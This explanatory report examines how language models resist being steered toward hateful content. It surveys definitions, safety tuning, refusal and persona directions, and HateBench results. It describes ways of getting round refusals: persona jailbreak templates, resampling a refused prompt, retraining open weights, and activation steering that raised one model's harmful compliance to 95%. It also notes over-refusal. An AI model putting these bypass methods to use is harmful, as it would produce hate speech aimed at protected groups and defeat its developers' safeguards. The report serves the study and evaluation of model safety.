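# Built-in resistance of language models to being steered toward hateful content

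## What counts as hateful content, and what it means for a model to resist

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies make chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, by training these programs further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests, including requests for hateful content. This resistance is "built in" to the extent that it comes from the trained model itself. The instructions, filters and settings around the model can also strengthen or weaken the resistance, and an outsider who sees a refusal usually cannot tell whether it came from the model or from something around it.

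Steering a model means pushing it toward a kind of output. Someone can steer a model toward hateful content by methods ranging from disguising a request to retraining the model. Judging how well a model resists requires a definition of failure, and the people who write rules about hate speech have never quite agreed on one.

### Where definitions agree and where they part

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* uses the definition from the UN's 2019 strategy on hate speech: any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group because of who they are. The definition covers religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender and any "other identity factor". The UN adds that international law has no universal definition of hate speech. In this report, hateful content means text that demeans, dehumanises or urges harm to people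 because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion, sex, sexual orientation or disability. This working definition applies the UN's to model output and names a few more characteristics.

Definitions of hateful content disagree partly about which groups to protect. *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023) compared human rights codes with the policies of five social media platforms from December 2022. They forbade much the same behaviour, but most definitions protected at least one group that no other did. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which governs Facebook, Instagram and Threads, protects caste and serious disease on their own, but age only in combination with another characteristic. Researchers' definitions vary as much as platforms' do. Among those collected in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), one by Röttger and colleagues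 covers age and pregnancy. Another, by Mandl and colleagues, covers groups in general and uses a sweeping insult against poor people as its example, so a model that wrote that insult would fail a test built on their definition but pass one built on Meta's.

Rules also differ in how severe the text has to be. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020) explains that the core offence in the European Union's Framework Decision on racism and xenophobia requires incitement to hatred or violence, and national courts decide what counts as incitement. German courts ask whether the words could create or sharpen a hostile attitude toward the group and whether the speaker intended this. Germany's criminal code punishes plain insult as a separate offence. According to *Right-wing German Hate Speech on Twitter* (2019), American law is narrower and mostly confined to speech against individuals. Meta goes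 further than any of these laws by removing mere insults about a protected group's character or intelligence. But it lets users allege mental illness on the basis of gender or sexual orientation, because such claims occur in political and religious debate.

The UN's Rabat Plan of Action sets out a more graded test for incitement, which weighs context, speaker, intent, content, extent and likelihood. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) cites the plan as an example of treating hate speech as a spectrum. Several of these factors can't yet be assessed when a model finishes a sentence, because the text is unpublished and has no audience, and the "speaker" is a program. A rule for models therefore has to rely mainly on the content and the request, which makes it blunter than the law and often stricter.

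The hardest cases contain hateful words without endorsing them. *xList-Hate* (2026), a checklist for classifying hate speech, includes a separate question about whether the speaker seems to advocate the message or to quote, condemn or satirise it. A classifier that ignores this difference will flag analysis and condemnation as hate. Meta allows users to repeat slurs to condemn or report them, or to use slurs to describe themselves, if the intention is clear. It also sometimes allows satire that mocks the hateful view. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for its models, forbids hateful content except for depictions in critical, analytical or educational contexts. Neither company's exceptions mention fiction. A request to write a bigot's speech for a novel may be sincere, but someone could copy the speech out of the novel and post it as hate without changing a word.

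Still, *xList-Hate* compared the definitions used by international bodies and platforms and found that all of them combined hostility with a protected target. A request for text that likens an ethnic group to vermin meets nearly all of these definitions, so studies that use flagrant requests can be compared reasonably well, while studies of jokes, stereotypes and insinuation are hard to compare. Overlapping labels make comparison harder. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 372 studies and sorted harmful output into toxic content, harassment, offensive language and bias, but warned that one text can belong to several categories. It placed Meta's rule on identity-based attacks under harassment. A published "toxicity" score may therefore mix hateful content with ordinary swearing.

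### How a chat model is made and run

A provider is a company that trains a model and releases it or sells access to it. The provider first pretrains the model to predict the next piece of text. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, usually between 10 and 100, and each layer mixes in information from the surrounding tokens. The model then outputs a probability for every token that might follow. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) reports that models of that time were usually pretrained on 5 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens.

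Much of that text comes from the internet and includes hateful content, which a model learns to continue as it does any other text. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that toxic output is unsurprising because providers first train their models on unfiltered online data.

After pretraining, the provider tunes the model, and this is the stage at which it learns to refuse requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the provider trains the model further on examples of good answers, many of them written by people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, the provider builds a predictor of their preferences, and the model learns to write answers that the predictor scores highly. Both kinds of tuning change the same weights that pretraining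 set, so no separate part of the program holds the ban on hateful text.

Once the product is running, the weights normally stay fixed and everything else reaches the model as input. The system prompt comes first and contains standing instructions from the application developer, the person or company that builds a product on the provider's model. (OpenAI calls this the "developer message" and reserves "system message" for text that OpenAI itself inserts.) The user's message comes next. OpenAI ranks its own fixed rules highest, followed by its system messages, the application developer's instructions, and the user's messages. The model has to learn this ranking in training, because it receives one long sequence of tokens, with markers for who wrote which part, and nothing in the basic design forces it to prioritize the higher-ranked parts.

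The provider or the application developer may add an external filter, a separate classifier that checks the prompt before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user, and blocks what it labels hateful. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly distinguishes the model, which the written rules describe, from the product, which also includes monitoring, policy enforcement and other layers. A tester who works through a company's website or paid interface may be measuring the model and these layers together. Testing the weights alone is easier with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because the tester decides what else runs with them.

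### Four routes of steering

The user's prompt is the most open route for steering a model, and its mildest use is a plain request. An adversarial prompt is written to get an output the model was trained to refuse, which researchers call jailbreaking. The user may assign the model a persona (a character or speaker to play), wrap the request in a story, or spread it over a long conversation. Web pages and documents that the model reads while it works enter its input in a similar way, though OpenAI's rules give such text no authority of its own.

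Microsoft's Tay is an early example of what users can do with this route alone. Microsoft released the chatbot on Twitter in 2016, and according to NPR, users baited it into making racist and antisemitic statements in less than 24 hours. Microsoft took it down and apologised. Tay came years before the tuning methods described above were in general use, so its failure doesn't show how current models would behave.

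A system prompt applies to every conversation in a product, and users may not know it exists. It can make a model more or less cautious. OpenAI also lets application developers supply "assistant" messages that the model never wrote, so that the model continues a conversation in which it appears to have already spoken. Users of a finished product normally can't do this.

Retraining changes a model's weights through the same procedure of small adjustments that trained it to refuse, but with different examples. The change lasts and affects everyone who uses the altered copy, whatever they type.

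The remaining route is through the model's internal activity, the vectors that pass from layer to layer as it generates text. Activation steering adds or removes a chosen direction in those vectors. If *h* is the vector at some layer and *v* is a direction associated with, for example, refusing, the simplest version replaces *h* with *h* + *αv*. The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative *α* pushes away from refusal. To remove the direction, one subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *v*. Steering doesn't change the prompt or the stored weights, and its effect ends when the intervention does.

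Access to the routes depends on who runs the model.

| Route | Access when the provider runs the model | Access to an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | Anyone who uses the product | Anyone |
| System prompt | Application developer and provider | Whoever runs a copy |
| Weights | Provider, and customers to whom it sells retraining as a service | Whoever downloads a copy |
| Internal activity | Normally the provider alone | Whoever downloads a copy |

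Someone with a downloaded copy of the model can use all four routes and run it without the external filter. The only obstacle left is the model's built-in resistance, which they can edit.

### Three claims about resistance

"The model resists" can mean that it refuses plain requests for hateful text, that it still refuses under attack, or that the product built on it rarely produces such text. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

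To test whether a model refuses plain requests for hateful content, testers send it a set of them and count the results. They usually report the refusal rate, which is the share of prompts the model declines to answer. Some studies instead report a hate rate, which is the share of answers, excluding refusals, that judges label hateful. If a model declines 60 of 100 prompts and judges label 10 of the other 40 answers hateful, the refusal rate is 60%, the hate rate is 25%, and 10% of the prompts led to hateful text. A model that rebuts a bigoted request has a lower refusal rate than one that declines it, even though the rebuttal isn't hateful. A high refusal rate doesn't prove good judgement, because the model may also decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a fault called over-refusal.

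Refusal under attack is a much larger claim, because nobody can list all the attacks. A test shows only that the model withstood the prompts in the test. OpenAI cautions that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in situations unlike those it trained on. A user may also get an answer by repeating a prompt the model has refused, because chat models commonly choose each token partly at random. If a prompt succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that refuses a prompt 99% of the time therefore has about a 63% chance of answering it at least once in 100 tries, which a patient user could make in an afternoon.

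How often a product emits hateful text depends on its traffic as much as on its model. Suppose one request in 10,000 seeks hateful content, the model writes it in 5% of those cases, and an external filter catches 90% of what the model writes. Hateful text then reaches a user in one in two million requests (0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.1). The model still complies with one hateful request in twenty, and anyone who ran the same weights without the filter would see that rate. A product can also start emitting hateful text without any retraining of its model. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages, which NPR linked to a new instruction in its system prompt.

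## How training produces the resistance, and what it looks like inside the model

A base model, which has been pretrained but not tuned further, has little resistance to hateful content. It inherits toxic and biased behaviour from the web text it learned from, according to *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026). That text also includes moderators' warnings, anti-racist essays and court reports, so a base model can produce both slurs and objections to them, and tuning makes use of both.

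### Filtering the web, and what it achieves

Developers can start preventing hateful output before pretraining, by leaving hateful text out of the training data, but most do little of this. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), the usual filters drop pages from particular web addresses or pages with explicit profanity, and remove only a small amount of harmful text. A profanity filter will miss a calm argument that some ethnic group is subhuman, and it may delete a conversation among gay men who use a reclaimed slur. Recent filtering is sometimes nearly as coarse. Beam's developers removed duplicates, sensitive personal information and "not safe for work" material, and left detection tailored to individual harms for future training, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

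It isn't obvious that stricter filtering would help. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Olmo-1B, a small open model, from scratch on mixtures of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and text from 4chan, an anonymous forum that they treated as almost entirely toxic. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added enough 4chan text to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the total, which ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, from different random starting points.

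They then had the models continue 3,000 passages from ToxiGen, a dataset whose toxic passages target 13 demographic groups, and an automatic scorer rated the continuations from 0 (harmless) to 100. The scorer measures toxicity in general, but the choice of passages brings the test closer to hateful content than most toxicity tests come. Without further treatment, more 4chan meant more toxic output, up to a share of 20%. Once the researchers applied some method of reducing toxicity, the order reversed:

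| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful and unbiased | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak activation steering away from toxicity | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong activation steering away from toxicity | 19.8 | 2.6 |

A second set of prompts gave the same pattern. Li and colleagues offer a geometrical explanation. A model has more concepts to represent than dimensions, so concepts overlap, and in their toy experiment a concept that was rare in training overlapped more with the others. With more examples, toxicity gets a more distinct direction, so training or steering can push against it while disturbing everything else less. In support of this, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity identified toxic text slightly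 but reliably better in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one.

The result has several limits. The gain from steering peaked when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, then shrank at higher proportions. Supervised fine-tuning hardly benefited from the added data. The strongest steering also raised the 10% model's prediction error on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, a larger rise than in the clean model. Without steering, the 4chan data did not make the model more robust. An automated search for adversarial prompts succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the 10% model. The 10% model did better only under strong steering, where the search succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the clean model. The experiments used a model with about a billion parameters, far smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots.

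In *DATE-LM* (2025), models whose training data included a small share of unsafe examples gave more toxic output than models trained only on benign ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate on one set of toxic prompts rose from 32.0% to 40.7%. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' results, because *DATE-LM* compared the models without a later detoxifying step, and Li and colleagues' models were also more toxic before that step.

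Filtering pretraining data has a better record against biological threats than against toxicity. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked that knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens meant to restore it. Maini and colleagues filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining data and then safety-tuned the resulting models, which were sometimes easier to break with adversarial prompts than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of those models, they found no consistent gain in resistance to retraining either.

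They suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not a propensity, which needs no precise knowledge. They call this speculation, but it fits hateful content well. Insulting a religious group takes vocabulary and a general grasp of how people demean each other, and a model could probably learn both from novels, newspapers and history books. If so, no realistic filter will leave a capable model unable to write hateful text, and the resistance has to come mainly from training the model not to write it.

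Safety training can begin during pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* varied when safety-oriented data were introduced and found that models did better in ordinary use when this happened at the start or a fifth of the way through. Developers usually teach models to refuse during tuning, though.

### Teaching a model to decline

In supervised fine-tuning, trainers pair a request for hateful text with an answer that declines or rebuts it. Training raises the probability of each token in that answer, as pretraining did for web pages. No set of pairs can cover every group, language and way of disguising a request, so the model has to generalise, and nobody specifies which features it generalises from. It might rely on the hostility of the request, or merely on the presence of a slur. A model that relies on slurs will refuse a historian who quotes one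 and comply with a hateful request that is worded politely.

Preference tuning works from comparisons between answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that Li and colleagues used for the preference-tuning row of the table, skips the predictor that reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on and trains on the pairs themselves. For a single pair it minimises the loss

*L* = −log *σ*( *β* × ( log( *π*(*a* | *x*) / *π*₀(*a* | *x*) ) − log( *π*(*b* | *x*) / *π*₀(*b* | *x*) ) ) )

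Here *x* is the prompt, *a* is the answer the judge preferred, and *b* is the answer the judge rejected. The term *π*(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the model being trained writes *a* after *x*, and *π*₀(*a* | *x*) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The logarithms are natural, and *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The larger the positive number *β*, the smaller the departure from the frozen copy needed to bring the loss down. Training averages *L* over all the pairs.

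Suppose *x* asks for a tirade against immigrants, *a* is a refusal and *b* is the tirade. At the start, the model and its frozen copy assign the same probabilities, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training makes the refusal ten times more likely and the tirade ten times less likely, then with *β* = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.49. Further shifts in the same direction reduce the loss by less and less. The formula therefore rewards shifting probability away from the tirade relative to where the model began, but it doesn't measure whether the model could still write one.

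Reinforcement learning can also use written rules. The model answers many prompts, a grader (often another language model with the rules in its input) scores the answers by those rules, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of training, alongside supervised examples and human feedback, among the processes that may go into a chat model. Written rules suit hateful content because they can state the difference between advocating a slur and quoting one, while a preference between two answers leaves the model to infer it. Training also reinforces answers that the grader mistakenly scores well.

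Beam's developers trained it for safety and capability separately until late in the process. They trained one copy of the model for capability with large-scale reinforcement learning, and another, starting from the pretrained model, on data about the principles it should follow. They then merged the two by distillation, training a final model to imitate both copies on text that the final model writes itself. The result is again a single set of weights, so finding the resistance requires examining what those weights do.

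### Directions for hate and for refusal

The most common way to look inside the model is to compare its activity on two sets of text. Researchers might give it hateful requests and then harmless requests on similar subjects. They record the vector at some layer for each text, average the vectors within each set, and subtract one average from the other. Whatever the sets have in common, such as grammar or the subject of immigration, roughly cancels out, leaving a direction that represents the difference between them. If the sets also differ in an unintended way, such as the hateful requests being shorter, the direction will reflect that too.

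In *SAFESTEER*, Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues (2025) computed separate directions for several kinds of harm, including a category that combined hate, harassment and violence. They then pushed the models toward the safe side while the models answered harmful questions. In the best settings, which used general instructions as the harmless text for contrast, unsafe answers in that category fell from 80% to none in Llama-2-7B and from 92.5% to none in Llama-3-8B. With closely matched harmless questions instead, unsafe answers fell only to 65% in Llama-2-7B. They still fell to none in Llama-3-8B, but its coherence rating dropped from 2.97 to 1.87, so some of its "safe" answers may simply have been poor answers.

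So these models represent hate, or at least a group of harms that includes it, distinctly enough for someone to use that representation to steer them. How a model comes to refuse is a separate question, and *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) recounts two earlier findings on it. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal corresponds to a direction, which researchers can read and manipulate. Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. If so, a model can represent a request as hateful and still answer it.

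Refusal depends only partly on the refusal direction. In *Who's asking?* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B directly against refusing, and its rate of answering harmful requests rose by only 7.7%. Steering the model's representation of how well-meaning its user was had a much larger effect. Several parts of the model's activity evidently affect the decision to refuse, and the "refusal direction" is one convenient way to influence it.

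A direction can also steer a behavior without being necessary for it. Gilg and colleagues found a direction in Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, that tracks which of two tasks the model will choose. Pushing along it during the choice moved the probability of choosing a given task from about 1% to about 99%, but deleting it left roughly 98% of the choices unchanged. This experiment examined choices between tasks, not refusals, but by the same reasoning, overcoming a refusal by pushing along a direction doesn't prove that the refusal depended on that direction alone.

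### What lies beneath a safe answer

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also studied how deep in the network a refusal forms. They used another language model to make 500 harmful requests look less blatant, on topics including hate speech, misinformation and crime, and kept 100 of them for testing. When they read answers directly from earlier layers, skipping the layers between them and the last, they often recovered harmful material even though the final output was a refusal.

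The ordinary output answered 39% of the test requests. The best single early layer answered about as many, at 40%, but a range of layers combined answered 55%, so different layers were blocking different requests. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that safety tuning installs local safeguards and does not reduce harmful capabilities throughout the model. Their automatic rater counted an answer as harmful if it merely showed willingness to help, and human raters agreed with one another only moderately, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Llama 2 is also several generations old, but the finding that harmful content forms early and safeguards act late has lasted.

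*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (Ganguli and Moraffah, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by another method. Each layer of a model has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Ganguli and Moraffah ran small Qwen and Llama models on pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, that differed in only a few keywords. They then reran the harmful prompt with one component's activity copied in from the harmless run, and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved toward the harmless case.

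Substitutions in the middle layers barely changed the output. In the late layers, they moved it much closer to the harmless case, mostly through the MLPs, but in the very last layer they moved it further away. Ganguli and Moraffah infer that early layers detect a prompt's harmfulness and that late MLPs turn it into harmful text. But a tuned model's most likely next token after a harmful prompt is often the start of a refusal, so moving the output closer to the harmless case could just as easily mean switching off the refusal as preventing the harm.

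The evidence is weaker for their further claim that a sparse set of neurons acts as the gate. They base it on the finding that no small block of neurons had a significant effect by itself, which would fit a mechanism spread over many neurons at least as well. The prompts were also harmful in general, not specifically hateful. The study supports the view that late layers matter to whether a model complies, but doesn't show what those layers do.

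### The assistant as a character

Lu and colleagues start from the character a model plays when it answers. A base model can continue the speech of any character from its pretraining data, and tuning trains it to play one, a helpful AI assistant. To locate the assistant among the other characters, they gave three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) system prompts for 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and trickster, and asked each role the same 240 questions. They averaged each model's activity over the answers that fit the role, which gave one vector per role.

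Only 4 to 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the differences between the roles. The largest ran from fantastical characters to professional roles such as analyst, evaluator and consultant, and the models' default behaviour lay almost at the professional extreme. Lu and colleagues call the direction from the average role to the default the Assistant Axis.

Much of this structure seems to predate tuning. Running the same text through the base version of Gemma gave nearly the same dimensions. Steering two base models, which had never been trained as assistants, along the axis from their tuned versions made them write more like therapists and consultants and describe themselves as friendly or helpful. Tuning apparently selects and sharpens a kind of character that the base model had already learned from the web, and adds details such as being an AI. The base models presumably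 learned bigoted characters from the web as well.

In Qwen 3 32B, the further a first answer lay from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model answered a harmful question in the next turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Answers near the assistant end very rarely led to harm. Distance alone doesn't determine harm, because an angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues then limited how far the model's activity could drift from the assistant end, correcting it automatically when it passed the limit. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama on prompts that assign a persona to elicit them, with no loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The prompts covered 44 categories of harm, so the figure isn't specific to hateful content.

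In an experiment by Gilg and colleagues, changing a model's internal activity overcame the assistant character's resistance when a prompt alone did not. They told Gemma-3-27B to play an evil man who takes pleasure in suffering and wants to help people write threats and toxic content. When asked what makes a meaningful life, the model declined to play him and gave a gentle answer about connection and growth. When the researchers shifted its activity along the preference direction, it answered as the evil character. Across a set of harmful requests, the shift raised compliance under the evil persona from 0% to 95%.

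The researchers derived the direction from the default assistant's choices among ordinary and harmful tasks, with no persona in play, so it isn't specific to evil. The same push on the default assistant changed its stance and its willingness to help, but a judge's ratings of how evil it sounded stayed at the bottom of the scale. The push seems to have amplified whichever character was present and overridden the model's refusal. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one model. In the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the researchers could identify preferences from internal activity even more accurately, but the steering they tried had almost no effect on the model's choices. That test was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen's different architecture may explain the result.

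### Recovering from a push

One large model sometimes recovers from activation steering without help. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects, such as how to calculate probability, while boosting a feature unrelated to the question, such as one for human body positions. Features are the separate, often interpretable components into which an auxiliary network can break down a model's activity. The models drifted off the subject. Occasionally one stopped, wrote that it had made a mistake, and returned to the question, even though the steering was still running.

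In Llama-3.3-70B, 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses contained such a restart, and 3.8% contained one that improved the answer. McKenzie and colleagues call the second figure the rate of endogenous steering resistance. It was under 1% in all four smaller models. Without steering, they saw no restarts in 7,892 trials. When they set 26 features they had associated with the behaviour to zero, the share of responses with a restart fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the share with a restart that improved the answer fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features of similar strength produced no reduction.

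A control experiment showed that visible text that doesn't fit the question is enough to set off a restart, so the model need not be sensing an intrusion into its own activity. The researchers took off-topic text written by steered models and gave it to an unsteered Llama as the start of its own answer. The unsteered model restarted more often than the steered one, in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. After a correction, the steered model kept to the subject better than it did when the researchers gave it an equally long on-topic passage to continue. The passage accounted for roughly half of the improvement, and the rest may come from the wording of the correction or from some internal mechanism.

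None of this shows that models resist steering toward hateful content. McKenzie and colleagues say that they didn't test steering toward harmful content and don't know which stage of training produces the effect. The effect also may not carry over to hateful content, because the model restarts when its answer doesn't match the question, and a hateful answer to a request for hateful text does match. If steering turned a recipe into a racist rant, the model might well break off, but perhaps only because the rant was off topic.

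Even with harmless distractions, more than 96% of steered responses contained no successful recovery. A standing instruction to notice and stop digressions raised the recovery rate to 14.8%. Any such resistance could also work against steering that pushes a model away from hate.

### A learned default, or something deeper

Tuning might give a model a habit of refusing while leaving its ability to write hateful text intact, or it might change more thoroughly what the model will produce. The strongest evidence for a habit is that someone with access to the model's internals can easily suspend it. When Gilg and colleagues pushed Gemma-3-27B along a single internal direction, with no persona and no retraining, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%. Its responses included posts designed to radicalise readers, which it could not have written if tuning had destroyed the ability.

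Li and colleagues cite earlier work with the same implication. In that work, Lee and colleagues found that preference tuning bypassed the mechanisms that produce toxic text but left them in place, and that a simple shift in the model's activity undid the protection. This is roughly what one would expect when the training objective rewards only a change in relative probabilities. Lu and colleagues conclude that tuning "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant character as a whole.

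The same experiments also support the case for something deeper. Steering made Gemma comply with harmful requests, but the default assistant never began to sound evil, so overriding its refusals did not replace its character. The part of that character that comes from pretraining also has a broader basis than a few rounds of tuning could provide. Gemma refused to play the evil man even though the prompt contained no hateful request, only an instruction to play him and a question about the meaning of life. To refuse, it had to recognise a cruel character as something to decline, which goes some way beyond matching forbidden words.

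These observations show that the resistance is broad and has roots, but it could still be a default that can be overridden. Work on safety cases, the structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable, offers a more demanding test. O'Brien and colleagues report a common view in that literature that if a model withstands many different kinds of tampering, it very likely lacks the internal machinery for the harm in question. Their own filtered models partly met this standard for knowledge of biological threats. No model in the studies above has met it for hateful content, and the resistance gave way in most of the models whose activity researchers deliberately shifted.

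The evidence so far suggests that the resistance is a learned default that draws on much of what the model absorbed in pretraining, and that a person who can change the model's internal activity can override it. Someone who can only type has to override it with words. Gemma's first answer to the evil persona, a refusal, shows that words can fail where changing the activity succeeds, but one refusal in one model is little evidence of how often this happens.

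## Plain requests and known adversarial prompts: how often models comply

Two research groups have sent chat models the same short requests, both plainly and inside published adversarial prompts, and counted the hateful answers. Some models wrote none, and one wrote them more than two-thirds of the time. The second group also retested several models whose weights had not changed and got quite different counts, so part of any change over time comes from measurement variation.

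### The HateBench test

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HATEBENCH*, needed machine-written hate speech to test hate speech detectors. They used six one-sentence requests, three inviting favourable or neutral comment on a group and three inviting hostile comment. They filled in the requests with 34 groups defined by race, religion, citizenship status, gender, sexual orientation or disability.

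The researchers then gave each model three versions of every request, one on its own and one inside each of two adversarial templates, which are reusable prompts with a slot for the request. Both templates came from an earlier collection of prompts found in public use and contain instructions to play a chatbot with no moral rules that swears and insults people. The researchers sent every version three times because the models choose tokens partly at random. This produced 6 × 34 × 3 × 3 = 1,836 outputs per model, of which 612 came from plain requests and 1,224 from requests inside templates.

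Two researchers labelled each output as hateful, not hateful or a refusal, using the UN's definition of hate speech, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well overall (0.846 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but their score was only 0.610 for OPT, an older model from Meta whose answers often made little sense.

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test and reran the same six models. They added OpenAI's small commercial model GPT-5-nano and two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, did most of the labelling.

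| Model (1,836 outputs each) | Hateful, Shen and colleagues | Refused, same study | Hateful, Becker and colleagues | Refused, same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 335 | 455 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 789 | 0 | 1,137 |
| Vicuna 7B | 703 | 693 | 874 | 201 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 677 | 339 | 873 | 111 |
| Dolly2 7B | 551 | 319 | 857 | 8 |
| OPT 6.7B | 310 | 703 | 742 | 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | not tested | not tested | 0 | 1,521 |
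| gpt-oss-20b | not tested | not tested | 0 | 1,520 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 1,253 | 6 |

The share of hateful outputs fell from 59% to 25% for GPT-3.5 and from 17% to zero for GPT-4. (Becker and colleagues print the count for the earlier GPT-4 figure as 312, but the row adds up only with 321.) The two newer OpenAI models also produced nothing that the judge labeled hateful. Mistral's model produced more hateful outputs than any other model and refused six times in 1,836.

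Safety training doesn't guarantee a low count of hateful outputs. Baichuan2's developers report that they filtered harmful text, fine-tuned the model for safety and used human feedback, yet nearly half of its outputs in the second study were hateful. OPT, by contrast, is a base model, and Dolly2's developers tuned it on 15,000 examples of ordinary tasks such as brainstorming and answering questions, so little in either model's training would lead it to refuse.

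### What the templates add

In the second study, which tested nine models, 734 of 5,508 outputs to plain requests were hateful (13%). When the requests were placed inside a template, 4,320 of 11,016 outputs were hateful (39%). In the first study, which tested six models, the rates were 9% for plain requests and 45% with a template.

These averages mix models that behave very differently. Three OpenAI models that wrote no hate produced a third of the outputs in the second study. The other six gave hateful text in response to 20% of plain requests and 59% of those wrapped in adversarial prompts. Only half of the plain requests asked for anything hostile. If all the hateful answers to plain requests came from that half, as seems likely, those six models complied with about 40% of plain hostile requests.

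The templates also raised the refusal rate in the second study, from 21% to 40%, whereas in the first study they had lowered it from 35% to 26%. This is probably because some models now recognise the templates and refuse, while others comply as readily as before. Among the responses that were not refusals, the hate rate rose from 17% to 66%.

This only partly measures how well a template gets a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, because the templates themselves call for abuse, and some models supplied it even when the request inside was harmless. Mistral's model produced 1,253 hateful outputs, but only 918 of its requests asked for hostile comment, so at least 335 of the hateful outputs answered a request for neutral or favourable comment. The same arithmetic gives at least 161 for GPT-3.5 in the first study.

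In the first study, GPT-4 often adopted the tone without producing hateful content. Shen and colleagues found profanity in 53% of its non-hateful outputs, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and some of these were compliments containing profanity. A test that counted profanity as hate would have given GPT-4 a much higher failure rate.

### Why the counts changed between the studies

Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT are a useful control. Becker and colleagues used the same downloadable versions as the first study, so the models' resistance can't have changed. Yet their hateful outputs rose from 2,241 to 3,346 in total, and their refusals fell from 2,054 (28% of requests) to 344 (under 5%).

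The AI judge's errors explain some of this rise. When Becker and colleagues had it relabel the original outputs, it labeled 748 non-hateful texts hateful, 270 hateful texts non-hateful, and 29 hateful texts refusals. It would therefore report about 12% more hate than people did on the same texts. The rise for the four open models was 49%, so something else must have contributed.

Different code may explain the discrepancy. The first group had not released the program that generated its outputs, and the second group wrote its own. Small differences in how a program formats a prompt can change how a chat model responds. The people who labelled the first set may also have used "refusal" loosely. OPT is a base model not trained to decline requests, so its 703 refusals look doubtful, and some may have been incoherent outputs. Becker and colleagues couldn't check because the first group's released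 data left out everything labelled a refusal.

None of this explains GPT-4's fall to zero. The judge erred toward labeling outputs hateful, and the open models' counts went up, so measurement errors should have raised GPT-4's count too. People checked a sample of 900 outputs, 100 from each model, and agreed with the judge on 788 (87.6%). They disagreed on 17 of GPT-4's outputs, all of them refusals that the judge had counted as harmless answers, so GPT-4's true number of refusals was probably nearer 1,450 than 1,137.

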